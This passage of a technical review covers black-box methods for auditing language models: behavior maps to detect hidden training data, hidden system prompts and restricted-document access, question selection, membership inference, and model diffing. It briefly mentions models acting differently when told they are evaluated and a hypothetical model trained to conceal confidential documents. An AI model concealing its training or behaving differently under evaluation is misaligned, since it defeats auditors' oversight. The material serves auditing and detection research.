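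with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. Here $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the variances $\gamma_{ij}$, $C$ is a constant, and $K$ depends on $d$ and on the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$. To keep the first term in the brackets constant while doubling the number of models, an auditor needs four times as many answers from each model, or eight times as many in total. The second term shrinks only with more repeats, so for models that answer at random the bound says little about a map built from one answer per query.

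The bound is better suited to comparing designs than to setting an exact sample size, because the auditor does not know its constants. Acharyya and colleagues chose values for some of these constants in their simulations. They also tried the bound on gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, with two queries and only four distinct patterns of behavior among the models. The error always stayed below the bound, but mapping 20 models took about 3,800 sampled answers per query from each model. Few auditors would pay for that many, and the experiments on hidden properties used one answer per query from each model.

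The condition that keeps $\lambda_d$ large may also be unrealistic. It holds if the collection has a fixed number of distinct average behaviors, each shared by a fair proportion of the models. Acharyya and colleagues suggest that many fine-tuned versions of a few base models would satisfy this condition. But fine-tuned versions of one model rarely have identical averages, and an auditor of training data is looking for the small differences between them.

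### Three experiments with small variants

The experiment on R. A. Fisher used the 550 versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, half with an added sentence about his statistics and half with one about eugenics. Helm and colleagues tried to predict how often each version would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?" from its answers to 100 other questions about him. They removed one label at a time and predicted it from the nearest neighbour on the map. The first dimension of the map clearly separated the statistics versions from the eugenics versions. Predictions improved with more queries and more models, although extra models made little difference when there were few queries.

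The test was easier than one with 550 unrelated models would have been, because Helm and colleagues wrote only 50 sentences and made ten further copies of each by adding the name of a fruit, such as "banana". When they hid one model's label, up to ten near-copies of that model were still in the labelled collection. They acknowledge that this probably affects the size of the error but do not think it affects the comparison between larger and smaller collections. That seems doubtful, because a larger random sample of the 550 also contains more near-copies of any given model. The embeddings also came from the base model's last layer, so the map was closely related to the audited models.

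The second experiment used the 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each version had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Each adapter was trained on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers. For 25 adapters, all the pairs came from six ordinary topics, such as health and sports. For the other 25, some of the pairs came from "Politics & Government", which stood in for sensitive information.

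The two groups separated on a two-dimensional map with ten questions about politics, but largely overlapped with ten questions from topics that appeared in none of the training sets. It took about 50 of these unrelated questions to match the accuracy of ten political ones. With the political questions, a model's position along the discriminant's direction correlated with how much political text it had learned from (Kendall's $\tau=0.42$, $p<0.01$), but too loosely to estimate the amount for a single model ($R^2=0.37$). With ten unrelated questions, the correlation was indistinguishable from chance ($\tau=0.08$).

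The classifier still did better than guessing when given enough unrelated questions. Helm and colleagues attribute this to general differences between the two kinds of training text, which affect a model's answers on every subject. These differences make detection easier in the experiment but complicate a real audit, because a classifier may pick up the style of one website's political forum and might then miss a model that learned political facts from textbooks.

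In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the toxicity and bias of 58 publicly available models. To measure toxicity, they gave each model prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, scored the answers with a separate neural network, and averaged the scores. They measured bias the same way, using another set of prompts and another scoring network. They built the map from the models' answers to prompts from the same collections, and predicted that each model would have the same score as its nearest neighbour.

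Helm and colleagues compared this with two simpler predictions, the average score of all the other models and the average score of a model's immediate relatives (those it was fine-tuned or merged from and those made from it). With enough prompts, the map gave lower errors than either, so it captured something about behavior that the family relationships did not. But all 58 models derive from Mistral-7B and belong to the family tree of one model, AlphaMonarch-7B.

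Anyone who can query a model can measure its toxicity directly, so the map only reduces the number of answers the auditor has to collect and score. No comparable direct measurement shows whether a model learned from confidential documents, so a wrong prediction about training data would be much harder to discover.

### Does the private model resemble the labelled ones?

The experiments on training data roughly met the assumption that the audited model comes from the same population as the labelled ones, because every model was a variant of the same base. A large private model on a map with 50 adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat would not meet it. The private model would differ from the adapted Llama models in size, original training data and phrasing, and these differences could be much larger than the effect of 500 training examples. The classifier would still return a label, but it might depend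 mainly on the differences between the base models.

The best evidence about unrelated models comes from predicting benchmark scores. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) used public answers to tasks in the HELM-Lite benchmark suite from up to 95 models by many developers. To predict a model's score, they removed its entire family from the labelled collection, so no Llama model was used to predict another Llama model's score. They built an eight-dimensional map from a few questions and fitted a linear regression to the known scores. The table gives the average absolute error of three ways to predict a full score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

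| Task | Average of the other models | Direct score, 4 questions | Map, 4 questions | Direct score, 64 questions | Map, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Medical exam | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Translation | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Mathematics | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

With four questions, the map did better than grading the model's four answers directly or guessing the average, so a map can carry information from one model family to another. By 64 questions, direct grading was more accurate in mathematics. General ability affects a model's answers to nearly every benchmark question, while a hidden instruction or a small body of training text may affect only a few. For the legal and medical tasks, the researchers also encoded only which option each model chose, so the method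 did not have to find subtle differences in free text.

Helm and colleagues make explicit two assumptions behind their guarantee for nearest-neighbour prediction. The first is that models close together on the map have similar scores:

$$|y(f)-y(f')|\le\gamma\,\|\psi-\psi'\|$$

for some constant $\gamma$, where $y$ is the score. A hidden training fact can violate this badly. If a company trains two models on the same material but adds confidential documents for one, and then teaches that one never to discuss them, the two may give nearly identical answers and have opposite labels. The second assumption is that the population contains models arbitrarily close to any model under audit, so that a large enough labelled collection will include a close neighbour.

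A frontier model can fail the second assumption because it is new. A nearest-neighbour rule can never predict a score above the highest in the labelled collection. Helm and colleagues consider this a minor restriction in practice, since most people evaluate ordinary models or check that a modification has done no harm. The restriction matters more to auditors of the newest private models.

Auditors could at least make the labelled collection more diverse by including old answers from models that no longer exist. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, make this possible by removing the requirement that every model answer the same questions. They compare all of one model's answers with all of another's, giving each pair of answers more weight the more similar the questions are. With one question per task and no other models from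 the same developer, their method's average error on 18 HELM tasks was 0.137, compared with 0.292 for grading the answer directly. With eight questions per task, direct grading had a lower error, 0.092 compared with 0.109.

This flexibility introduces another source of error. If two copies of the same model each answer one question, and the questions differ, the copies will appear as far apart as their answers. Such effects should mostly average out if every model's questions are sampled at random, as they were in Helm and colleagues' experiments. They note that in real records, the benchmarks used to test a model depend on its developer, release date and expected performance. An auditor could then mistake a difference in testing history for a difference between models.

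A convincing test of whether a classifier for hidden training data transfers to new base models would need several unrelated base models, each with some versions trained on the material and some not. The auditor would train the classifier on versions of all but one base model and test it on versions of the one left out. None of the experiments on training data described here did this. Before trusting a verdict on a private model, an auditor should also check the model's distance from its nearest labelled neighbour. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between labelled neighbours, the auditor should report no verdict.

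The assumption is easier to satisfy when the hidden property is a system prompt. If a company lets customers write their own system prompts, an auditor can set up the same private model with and without the suspected instruction, as the researchers did with mistral-small. The labelled models then share the audited model's weights. But the operator's real prompt may contain other instructions that the auditor's versions lack.

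### Testing for one particular text

Black-box membership inference needs no labelled models because it tests only whether a model's training data included a particular text. It relies on the fact that texts tend to be more predictable to a model if it was trained on them. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates that predictability from sampled answers alone. For each word of the text, the method gives the model the preceding words, repeatedly samples the next word, and records how often the sample matches or resembles the real word. It then averages the logarithms of these estimates over the text.

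Some texts are predictable to any model, so Niu and colleagues repeat the procedure twice more, once with known training texts placed before the text and once with texts known to be absent from the training data. They score the text by the difference between these two results, relative to the result with nothing added. With ten samples per word, the three runs take 750 requests for a 25-word text.

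On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, the method identified an average of 42% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. For Claude-4.5-Haiku alone, it identified 22.1%. The test set contained 120 training texts and 120 others. If only one in a hundred suspected texts were in the training data, a test with the same average rates would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the texts it flagged.

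Membership inference suits an auditor who has a specific document, such as a leaked contract, and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. It requires example texts already known to be in or out of the training data, but no collection of related models. When the suspicion is broader, such as that a model was trained on a certain kind of confidential material, the model map is a better fit. The auditor doesn't need the documents, but must be able to train models on similar ones.

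## Choosing which questions to ask

Whether a map separates two groups of models depends largely on the questions used to make it. In the 2024 experiment on training data, political questions separated the models far better than unrelated ones. Helm and colleagues ran a larger version in 2026 with 100 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. As before, half of the adapters had political posts in their training data. The posts made up between 10% and 100% of that data. The map separated the two groups clearly with five political questions and much less with five trivia questions.

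The choice of questions can change the measured distance between two models even when the models stay the same. An adapter trained on political posts probably answers a question about fireworks laws differently from one trained on posts about health and sports. Both will give much the same answer to a trivia question, and any small differences in wording have little to do with politics. Since the distance between two models is an average over the questions, a map based on trivia mostly shows those unrelated differences.

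The answers to a signal query separate models that have the audited property from models that lack it, and the answers to an orthogonal query do not. The same query can be a signal query in one audit and orthogonal in another. For example, *Forty Questions* (2026) compares a model's one-word replies to requests such as "Name a color" with the replies of 94 known models, and forty replies identify the right model 92.5% of the time. But the color a model names is probably little evidence of whether it learned from political posts.

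### The discriminative factorization

Helm and colleagues make the distinction precise by splitting each distance into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the two models. Let $\Delta_q(f,f')$ be the squared distance between the embedded answers of models $f$ and $f'$ to query $q$. A discriminative factorization of rank $r$ writes it as

$$\Delta_q(f,f')=\alpha_1(q)\,\phi_1(f,f')+\dots+\alpha_r(q)\,\phi_r(f,f').$$

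Each $\ell$ from 1 to $r$ indexes a direction in which models can differ. The weight $\alpha_\ell(q)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly query $q$ brings out differences in that direction. The nonnegative sensitivity $\phi_\ell(f,f')$ measures how much models $f$ and $f'$ differ in that direction.

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of a company's chatbots can read restricted documents about finance or staff. A question about revenue forecasts might have weights $(0.9,\,0)$ for finance and staff, a question about salaries $(0,\,0.8)$, and a question about the company's main product $(0,\,0)$. One chatbot reads only public documents and another also reads the staff files, so the pair's sensitivities are $(0,\,1)$. The squared distances between them on the three questions are 0, 0.8 and 0. If the auditor leaves out the salary question, both chatbots are represented by the same point.

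Such a factorization always exists, because one could give every possible query its own direction. It is useful when $r$ is small. Helm and colleagues expect this in practice because they think a change such as a new system prompt alters a model in only a few ways. In the special case where each sensitivity is the squared difference between two numbers, one per model, the factorization is the same as INDSCAL, a 1970 method for analyzing how different people judge similarity, with queries in place of people.

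The zero-set of a direction is the set of queries that have weight 0 in that direction. Its probability $\rho_\ell$ is the chance that a randomly drawn query falls in the zero-set and so gives no information about the direction. A query is formally orthogonal if it lies in every zero-set, which requires all the models to have the same embedded response distribution for that query. This is stricter than the informal meaning. For example, a trivia question on which models differ for reasons unrelated to politics is orthogonal only in the informal sense.

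### How many questions are enough

If an auditor draws $m$ queries independently, the chance that all of them miss direction $\ell$ is $\rho_\ell^m$. Adding these chances over all the directions gives an upper limit on the chance of missing at least one. If the queries miss none, any two models whose embedded response distributions differ have a positive distance between them, and a suitable classifier with enough labelled models can then beat guessing. Writing $\rho$ for the largest $\rho_\ell$, and assuming that half of the models have the property and that the embedding keeps some information about it, Helm and colleagues prove

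$$\Pr[\text{no classifier beats guessing}]\;\le\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^m+\gamma(n)\;\le\;r\rho^m+\gamma(n).$$

The term $\gamma(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number $n$ of labelled models grows. If the embedding is injective, a bound of the same form limits the probability that the error exceeds the lowest achievable error by more than a chosen margin.

To keep the total below a tolerance $\delta$, the auditor can allow $\delta/2$ for each term. Solving $r\rho^m=\delta/2$ for $m$ and rounding up gives the query budget

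$$m^*=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\delta/2r)}{\ln\rho}\right\rceil.$$

If $\rho=0.7$, so that 70% of queries miss a given direction, and $\delta=0.05$, then with one direction $\ln(0.025)/\ln(0.7)=10.3$ and the auditor needs 11 queries. With five directions, $\ln(0.005)/\ln(0.7)=14.9$ and the auditor needs 15. Extra directions add few queries because $r$ enters only through its logarithm. The zero-set probability $\rho$ matters much more. With one direction and $\rho=0.95$, the auditor needs 72 queries. For a behavior that appears only after a rare trigger phrase, $\rho$ would be so close to 1 that random questions would have almost no chance of finding it.

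More queries cannot make up for missing labelled models, because they do not change $\gamma(n)$. Helm and colleagues show this with simulated models that have $r$ yes-or-no traits, where a model's class depends on whether its number of traits is odd or even. An auditor who knows nine traits out of ten can still only guess the class. Ten traits allow 1,024 combinations, and 100 labelled models can cover at most 100 of them. More queries identify the audited model's combination more precisely, but usually no labelled model has that combination, so the auditor has no label to copy. The failure rate stayed near 50% regardless of the number of queries.

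Real audits should be easier than this. If the two classes form bell-shaped clusters of the same shape on the map, the extra error of a standard linear classifier is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of labelled models, so doubling $n$ roughly halves the extra error. The choice of models also matters when there are few. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from random sets of 20 reference models. On legal reasoning, the lower and upper quartiles of the error across these sets were 0.054 and 0.134.

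### Estimating which questions carry signal

An auditor doesn't know the weights in advance but can estimate them from the labelled collection. Helm and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. **Collect pilot answers.** Every labelled model answers a pilot set of queries. The auditor builds a matrix with one row per query and one column per pair of models, whose entries are the squared distances between the two models' answers. With 200 queries and 100 models, it has 200 rows and 10,000 columns.
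2. **Estimate the rank.** If the factorization holds exactly, the matrix has $r$ nonzero singular values, which measure how much of the matrix each independent pattern accounts for. Real data have noise, so the auditor looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. For values of 10, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, the largest ratio comes after the first value, and the estimated rank is 1.
3. **Estimate the weights.** With rank 1, the first left singular vector has one entry per query, proportional to that query's weight. With a higher rank, the singular vectors mix the directions together, and the auditor applies a standard rotation (varimax) to try to separate them.
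4. **Sort the queries.** The auditor fits a mixture of two bell curves to the sizes of the estimated weights. Queries that belong to the curve nearer zero are the estimated orthogonal queries, and that curve's share of the mixture is the estimate of $\rho$.

With rank 1, a query's estimated weight is roughly proportional to the average squared distance between models on that query, so the procedure picks out the queries on which the models' outputs differ most.

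### Three audit tasks

Helm and colleagues tested the procedure on three collections in which they had set the property themselves. These included the LoRA adapters and the 100 mistral-small configurations. Half of the configurations had the hidden instruction to prefer natural approaches, and the other half had a sentence telling the model to judge options on their merits.

The third contained 120 chatbots for a fictional company, all running ministral-8b with retrieval, in which software searches a document store and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Sixty could search only public documents. Of the rest, 20 could also search restricted finance documents, 20 restricted staff documents, and 20 both. The public store included some material on finance and staff, so that a compliant chatbot could say something about them too.

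For each task, the researchers wrote or collected 100 questions that should reveal the property and 100 that should not. The procedure sorted the questions without access to these labels. The adjusted Rand index measures how well its groups matched the intended ones. A score of 1 means the groups are identical, and random sorting would score 0 on average.

| Task | Signal queries by design | Orthogonal queries by design | Estimated rank | Adjusted Rand index |
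|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in the training data | Political questions | Trivia | 1 | 0.172 |
| Hidden instruction | Requests for recommendations | Factual questions | 1 | 0.182 |
| Restricted documents | Finance and staff questions | General company questions | 1 | 0.149 |

In each task, randomly relabelling the queries matched the design this closely in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries. The agreement is still modest, since an index of 0.17 here corresponds to placing about seven queries in ten on the intended side, and guessing would place five.

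The estimate may be right about some of the mismatches. For example, "Who's the President of your country?" is a political question, but most of the adapters may answer it alike. However, sets of the designed signal queries led to lower classification error than sets of the estimated ones in all three tasks, so the researchers' knowledge of the subject was more useful than the estimate. An auditor who knows what to look for should start by writing questions about it.

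The estimate is more useful to an auditor who lacks that knowledge. With 80 labelled models, the estimated signal queries did at least as well as a random mix of all the queries at every budget, and the mix did at least as well as the estimated orthogonal queries. The gap was largest for the restricted documents, where the error was close to zero with ten estimated signal queries but still above 10% with about 20 estimated orthogonal queries.

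The next table gives the error rates of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, when the auditor draws only from the designed signal queries. The hidden-instruction task used ministral-8b for this comparison.

| Signal queries asked | Politics in the training data | Hidden instruction | Restricted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 17% |
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 5% |
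| 10 | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| 25 | 14% | 13% | 0% |
| 100 | 12% | 4% | 0% |

The classifier also affects these numbers. With 100 questions on the hidden instruction, a linear classifier made almost no errors, while a nearest-neighbour rule still got 15% wrong.

The budget formula is a poor guide to these error rates, because it guarantees only that beating a coin toss is possible. For the hidden instruction, the estimated $\rho$ was 0.41, which gives a budget of five queries at $\delta=0.05$, but five signal queries left an error of 33%. For the restricted documents, $\rho$ was 0.69, which gives a budget of ten, but five signal queries already brought the error down to 5%. The formula gives a larger budget for the easier task because $\rho$ depends on how many queries carry any signal, not on how strong the signal is. A chatbot that quotes an internal salary band can be identified from one answer,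 while a slight preference for herbal tea takes many answers to notice. The estimate of $\rho$ also depends on the distance. With plain instead of squared distances, it fell from 0.41 to 0.17 for the hidden instruction.

### Limits of the estimate

Completely uninformative questions seem to be rare. Even the queries designed to be orthogonal allowed better-than-chance classification in all three tasks, and most queries had estimated weights above zero. Helm and colleagues suggest that a question about sports, for example, may touch on politics through sports betting laws. They propose replacing the zero-set probability with the chance that the total signal from the queries falls below some threshold, but have not worked this out.

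An estimated rank of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Squared distances are never negative, and a matrix of them usually has one dominant singular value because its entries have a positive average. The simulations reliably recovered higher ranks, but the factorization held exactly in those simulations. The researchers built two kinds of access into the restricted-documents task, yet the estimated rank was still 1, with the first singular value 3.7 times the second. Finance and staff questions both had large weights in the first direction, and the contrast between them appeared only in the second direction.

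The bound treats directions as separate and equally necessary, but in real collections they may be correlated. An auditor who trusts a rank of 1 may pick the ten questions with the largest weights, all of which turn out to be about finance. A chatbot with access only to the staff files would then look compliant.

The procedure needs a collection of models but not their labels, so it finds questions on which the models differ for any reason. The three tasks were designed so that the audited property was a main source of difference. With models from many developers, however, the procedure would probably give the largest weights to questions that distinguish the developers. An auditor can check for this by comparing, for each question, the average distance between models with different labels and the average distance between models with the same label. If the two are about equal, the answers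 reveal little about the property, whatever the question's weight.

The pilot also requires many queries. Asking 100 models 200 questions each means collecting 20,000 answers before the auditor contacts the audited model. This is worthwhile if queries to the audited model are expensive or conspicuous, or if the auditor will use the same collection many times.

### Other ways to select questions

An auditor can score whole sets of questions instead of single questions. In their work on cached responses, Helm and colleagues found that with some random sets of fewer than ten questions, their map-based predictions were much better than direct grading, while with others they were no better or even worse. They therefore draw many random sets, build a map of the reference models from the stored answers to each set, and fit a linear regression from map positions to the known benchmark scores. They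 keep the set whose regression has the highest $R^2$. On one mathematics task with eight questions, the chosen set gave a lower error on new models than the average random set, but the advantage faded as the number of questions grew.

When there are few reference models, this method can choose a set that scored well by chance. With 20 models and eight map dimensions, coordinates unrelated to the scores would still reach an $R^2$ of about 0.42 on average, and the best of many random sets would score higher. The chosen set beat the average one even with 20 reference models, but judging each set on models left out of the regression is safer. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) includes a baseline that does this. The baseline tries 10,000 random sets, fits a regression on 75% of the models for each, and keeps the set with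 the lowest error on the other 25%.

Their own method does better by avoiding questions that repeat one another. It relies on mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method starts with the question whose scores are most informative about the full benchmark score $Y$. It then repeatedly adds the question $X_i$ with the highest value of

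$$\frac{I(X_i,Y)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{X_j\in C}I(X_j,X_i)},$$

where $C$ is the set chosen so far. The numerator rewards relevance, and the denominator penalizes overlap with earlier choices. In the chatbot audit, a second finance question that exposes the same chatbots as the first would have a large denominator, so a staff question would have a better chance of coming next. The estimated weights of the factorization offer no such protection, since they ignore overlap.

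With 30 or 50 source models, Bowyer and colleagues predicted benchmark scores more accurately than earlier methods, but their method performed poorly with very few source models. They also improved several earlier methods by keeping the selected questions and changing only the regression, so a poor prediction doesn't always mean the questions were bad. To look for a hidden property, an auditor would have to predict a label for that property instead of a benchmark score, which their experiments do not test.

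Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can also search for good combinations of questions. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, trained such a program to choose questions for LLMmap, the classifier that identifies models from their answers. The program chose three questions from a pool of 50. With them, LLMmap identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts, compared with 148 for three random questions. Eight of the 21 extra successes came from a single model, SmolLM2. The test covered only nine models, the same nine used to choose the questions, so the questions might work less well on other models.

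Each of these methods is easiest to use when all the labelled models have answered the same pool of questions. That is a problem if an auditor wants to add questions after some of the models have gone offline. The later method of Helm and colleagues can work around this by comparing answers to similar questions. In a simulation where each model answered four questions per task, the original map did worse than direct grading when no two models shared a question, but it matched the newer method when one question in four was shared. An auditor who writes new questions should therefore keep at least a few old ones that the retired models answered.

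## Finding and naming what differs between two models

An auditor who measures a large distance between two versions of a chatbot still doesn't know what changed. The distance could be the same whether the new version refuses more requests or gives worse financial advice. The coordinates of an ordinary text embedding don't help, because the individual numbers have no meaning that anyone can look up. Reading the answers side by side works for a few dozen prompts, but a change that affects 3% of answers is easy to miss among a thousand pairs.

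Researchers have automated this reading in two ways. One is to use a reference representation with named coordinates, so the auditor can see which ones differ. The other is to give both models' answers to a language model and ask it to describe the differences.

### A vector whose coordinates have names

Jiang and colleagues take the first approach, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model. For each token of an answer, the reader computes an activation vector $x$. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes it as a longer list of 65,536 numbers $a$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

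$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$ while nearly all entries of $a$ are zero. Under that constraint, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as dogs. A language model names each feature by reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, then proposing a label that fits only the first ten.

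The researchers count feature $i$ as present in an answer if its maximum over the tokens, $\max_t a_i(t)$, is above zero. Once models A and B have answered the same prompts, they rank the features by

$$\delta_i=p_i(A)-p_i(B),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a model's answers that contain feature $i$. If an "offers further help" feature appears in 700 of A's 1,000 answers and 240 of B's, the difference is 46 percentage points. To compare A with several models at once, they subtract the highest frequency among the others, so a feature ranks high only if it sets A apart from all of them.

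Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then relabels the top 200 features using examples from the answers under study, and condenses the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, it judges whether each hypothesis applies to each answer. The percentages Jiang and colleagues report for differences between models come from these judgments.

The method does not need the weights of A or B. Interpretability researchers usually train an SAE on the activations of the model they want to understand, which requires white-box access. Here the activations come from the reader, which needs only text, so one reader and one SAE can process answers from any number of private models. However, the auditor learns only about the text. If a sarcasm feature activates more often on A's answers, the reader has detected more sarcasm in them, but this does not show how A's network produces it.

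Named features can capture properties that ordinary embeddings miss. In a search of a collection of texts for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text that discussed the problem, while the SAE returned an actual example, which repeated "de la peur et" over and over.

When we take the maximum, however, a longer answer gives every feature more chances to activate. If A writes much more than B, many features will probably look more common in A for that reason alone, and no single coordinate records length.

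### Differences the researchers knew about

To test the method on known differences, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones. They also compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others. GPT-5 then scored how well the five features with the largest frequency differences matched the true tone or genre, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. The top feature for the casual tone was about slang and informal speech. The top feature for the organized tone was about transitions between questions and answers in teaching material, which is related but would not lead many auditors to the right description.

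A much simpler method did about as well. When GPT-5 read both sets of texts and named the main difference in one sentence, it scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. The comparison may favor the SAE, because under the scoring instructions, the closest match counts when there are several descriptions. The test was also fairly easy, since a change of tone affects every answer.

### Differences between frontier models

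The researchers next compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other frontier models. Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which ranked second. It also asked users for more context 46 points more often than GPT-5, and added disclaimers about its own reliability about 20 points more often than a Qwen3 model. One prompt described a carton of eggs and asked how many eggs had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle mentioned no basket, answered several possible readings, and invited the user to clarify.

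Jiang and colleagues built two baselines in which a language model lists the differences for each prompt and then summarizes or clusters them. One baseline also found Grok-4's closing offers of help, with the same 46-point lead. The SAE method found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced garbled special characters 35 points more often than any other model, but neither baseline reported this. A language model comparing responses by meaning may overlook such characters.

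The baselines used 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE method. To find what distinguished each of three models from all the rest, the SAE method processed 3.5 million tokens and the baselines 25 to 28 million. The difference is largest in this setting because the reader processes each answer once and the auditor can reuse the result in every comparison. With only two models, the SAE method processed 0.7 million tokens and the baselines 1.3 to 1.7 million. These counts exclude training the SAE, which the company Goodfire had already done.

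Another experiment bears on whether a model behaves differently when it detects an audit. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,000 coding problems with and without a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated. With the prompt, step-by-step analysis became 22 points more common. But a prompt stating that the model was deployed in production made step-by-step breakdowns 18 points more common, so much of the change may come from having any system prompt. To isolate the effect of evaluation, an auditor should compare the two prompts with each other.

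The method can also track how one company's models change over time. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and kept the features whose frequency rose with every release. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs. Personalized offers to follow up appeared with GPT-4.1. List-like layouts and hyphenated technical terms also became more common.

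They then looked for features of the prompt that had become more strongly associated with features of the answer. This left about 70 pairs, from which they picked one largely out of interest. The pair suggested that newer models, when asked to play a character, more often describe objects as if they were alive. To check this, they generated 185 new role-play prompts. The behavior increased over the generations, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time. Because the prompts were new, this is better evidence than the Grok-4 figures, which the researchers seem to have computed on the same answers they used to form the hypotheses.

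An auditor who can see the training data can apply the same search to it. A search of 10,000 examples used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model, showed that answers to certain mathematics prompts tended to include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and also used it for some coding problems with several parts and a named character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

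### Asking a language model to describe the differences

An auditor may not need an SAE. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an improved language-model method with an adapted version of the SAE method. Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the one by Jiang and colleagues, so the results are unlikely to stem from a wish to discredit the SAE method.

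In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts and lists how they differ. Software replaces the model names with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, a clustering algorithm groups them, and Gemini summarizes each group as one hypothesis. The hypothesis is about whichever model most of the group's descriptions referred to, and the researchers discard the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of the descriptions.

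One important change to the SAE method was to give the reader the prompt along with the answer. The reply "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts. For a hypothesis $h$ and the pair of answers to prompt $i$, a judge decides which model shows the behavior more strongly, without being told which one the hypothesis names. The verdict $J_i(h)$ is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if it picks neither. With $n$ prompts, frequency and accuracy are

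$$f(h)=\frac{\#\{i:J_i(h)\neq0\}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h)=\frac{\#\{i:J_i(h)=1\}}{\#\{i:J_i(h)\neq0\}}.$$

Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the behavior distinguishes the two answers, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it identifies the right model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

A single difference in frequency combines the two measures, because it equals $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h)-1)$. A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A safety auditor would usually want to know about the first and might ignore the second.

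The researchers first used a model with a planted difference, so they knew what the methods should find. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such fine-tuning can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The researchers also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of its successor. Nobody outside Google knew in advance how those two models differed.

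| Comparison | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-advice model and original | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Risky-advice model and original | SAE | Gives potentially harmful advice, often in an oversimplified or overconfident way | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Risky-advice model and original | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
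| Gemini preview and stable version | Language model | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview and stable version | SAE | Uses the pipe and hyphen characters of table syntax | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Both methods detected the harmful advice. The 100% accuracy is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and a true accuracy of 84% would produce 17 correct verdicts out of 17 about one time in 20. Sorting these hypotheses by difference in frequency would put the harmful advice last, at 0.03, compared with 0.73 for the shorter answers.

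Only the language-model method detected the difference in answer length, although the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's 496. This fits the earlier point that a vector of maxima has no coordinate for length.

For the two Gemini versions, Kempf and colleagues confirmed the main finding by searching the answers for table syntax, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of answers with typeset equations also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%. This increase was explicit in the SAE method's output but only implied in the language-model method's. The hypotheses about Gemini were less accurate on average than those about the fine-tuned models (63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method), so ordinary updates are probably harder to describe than deliberate fine-tuning.

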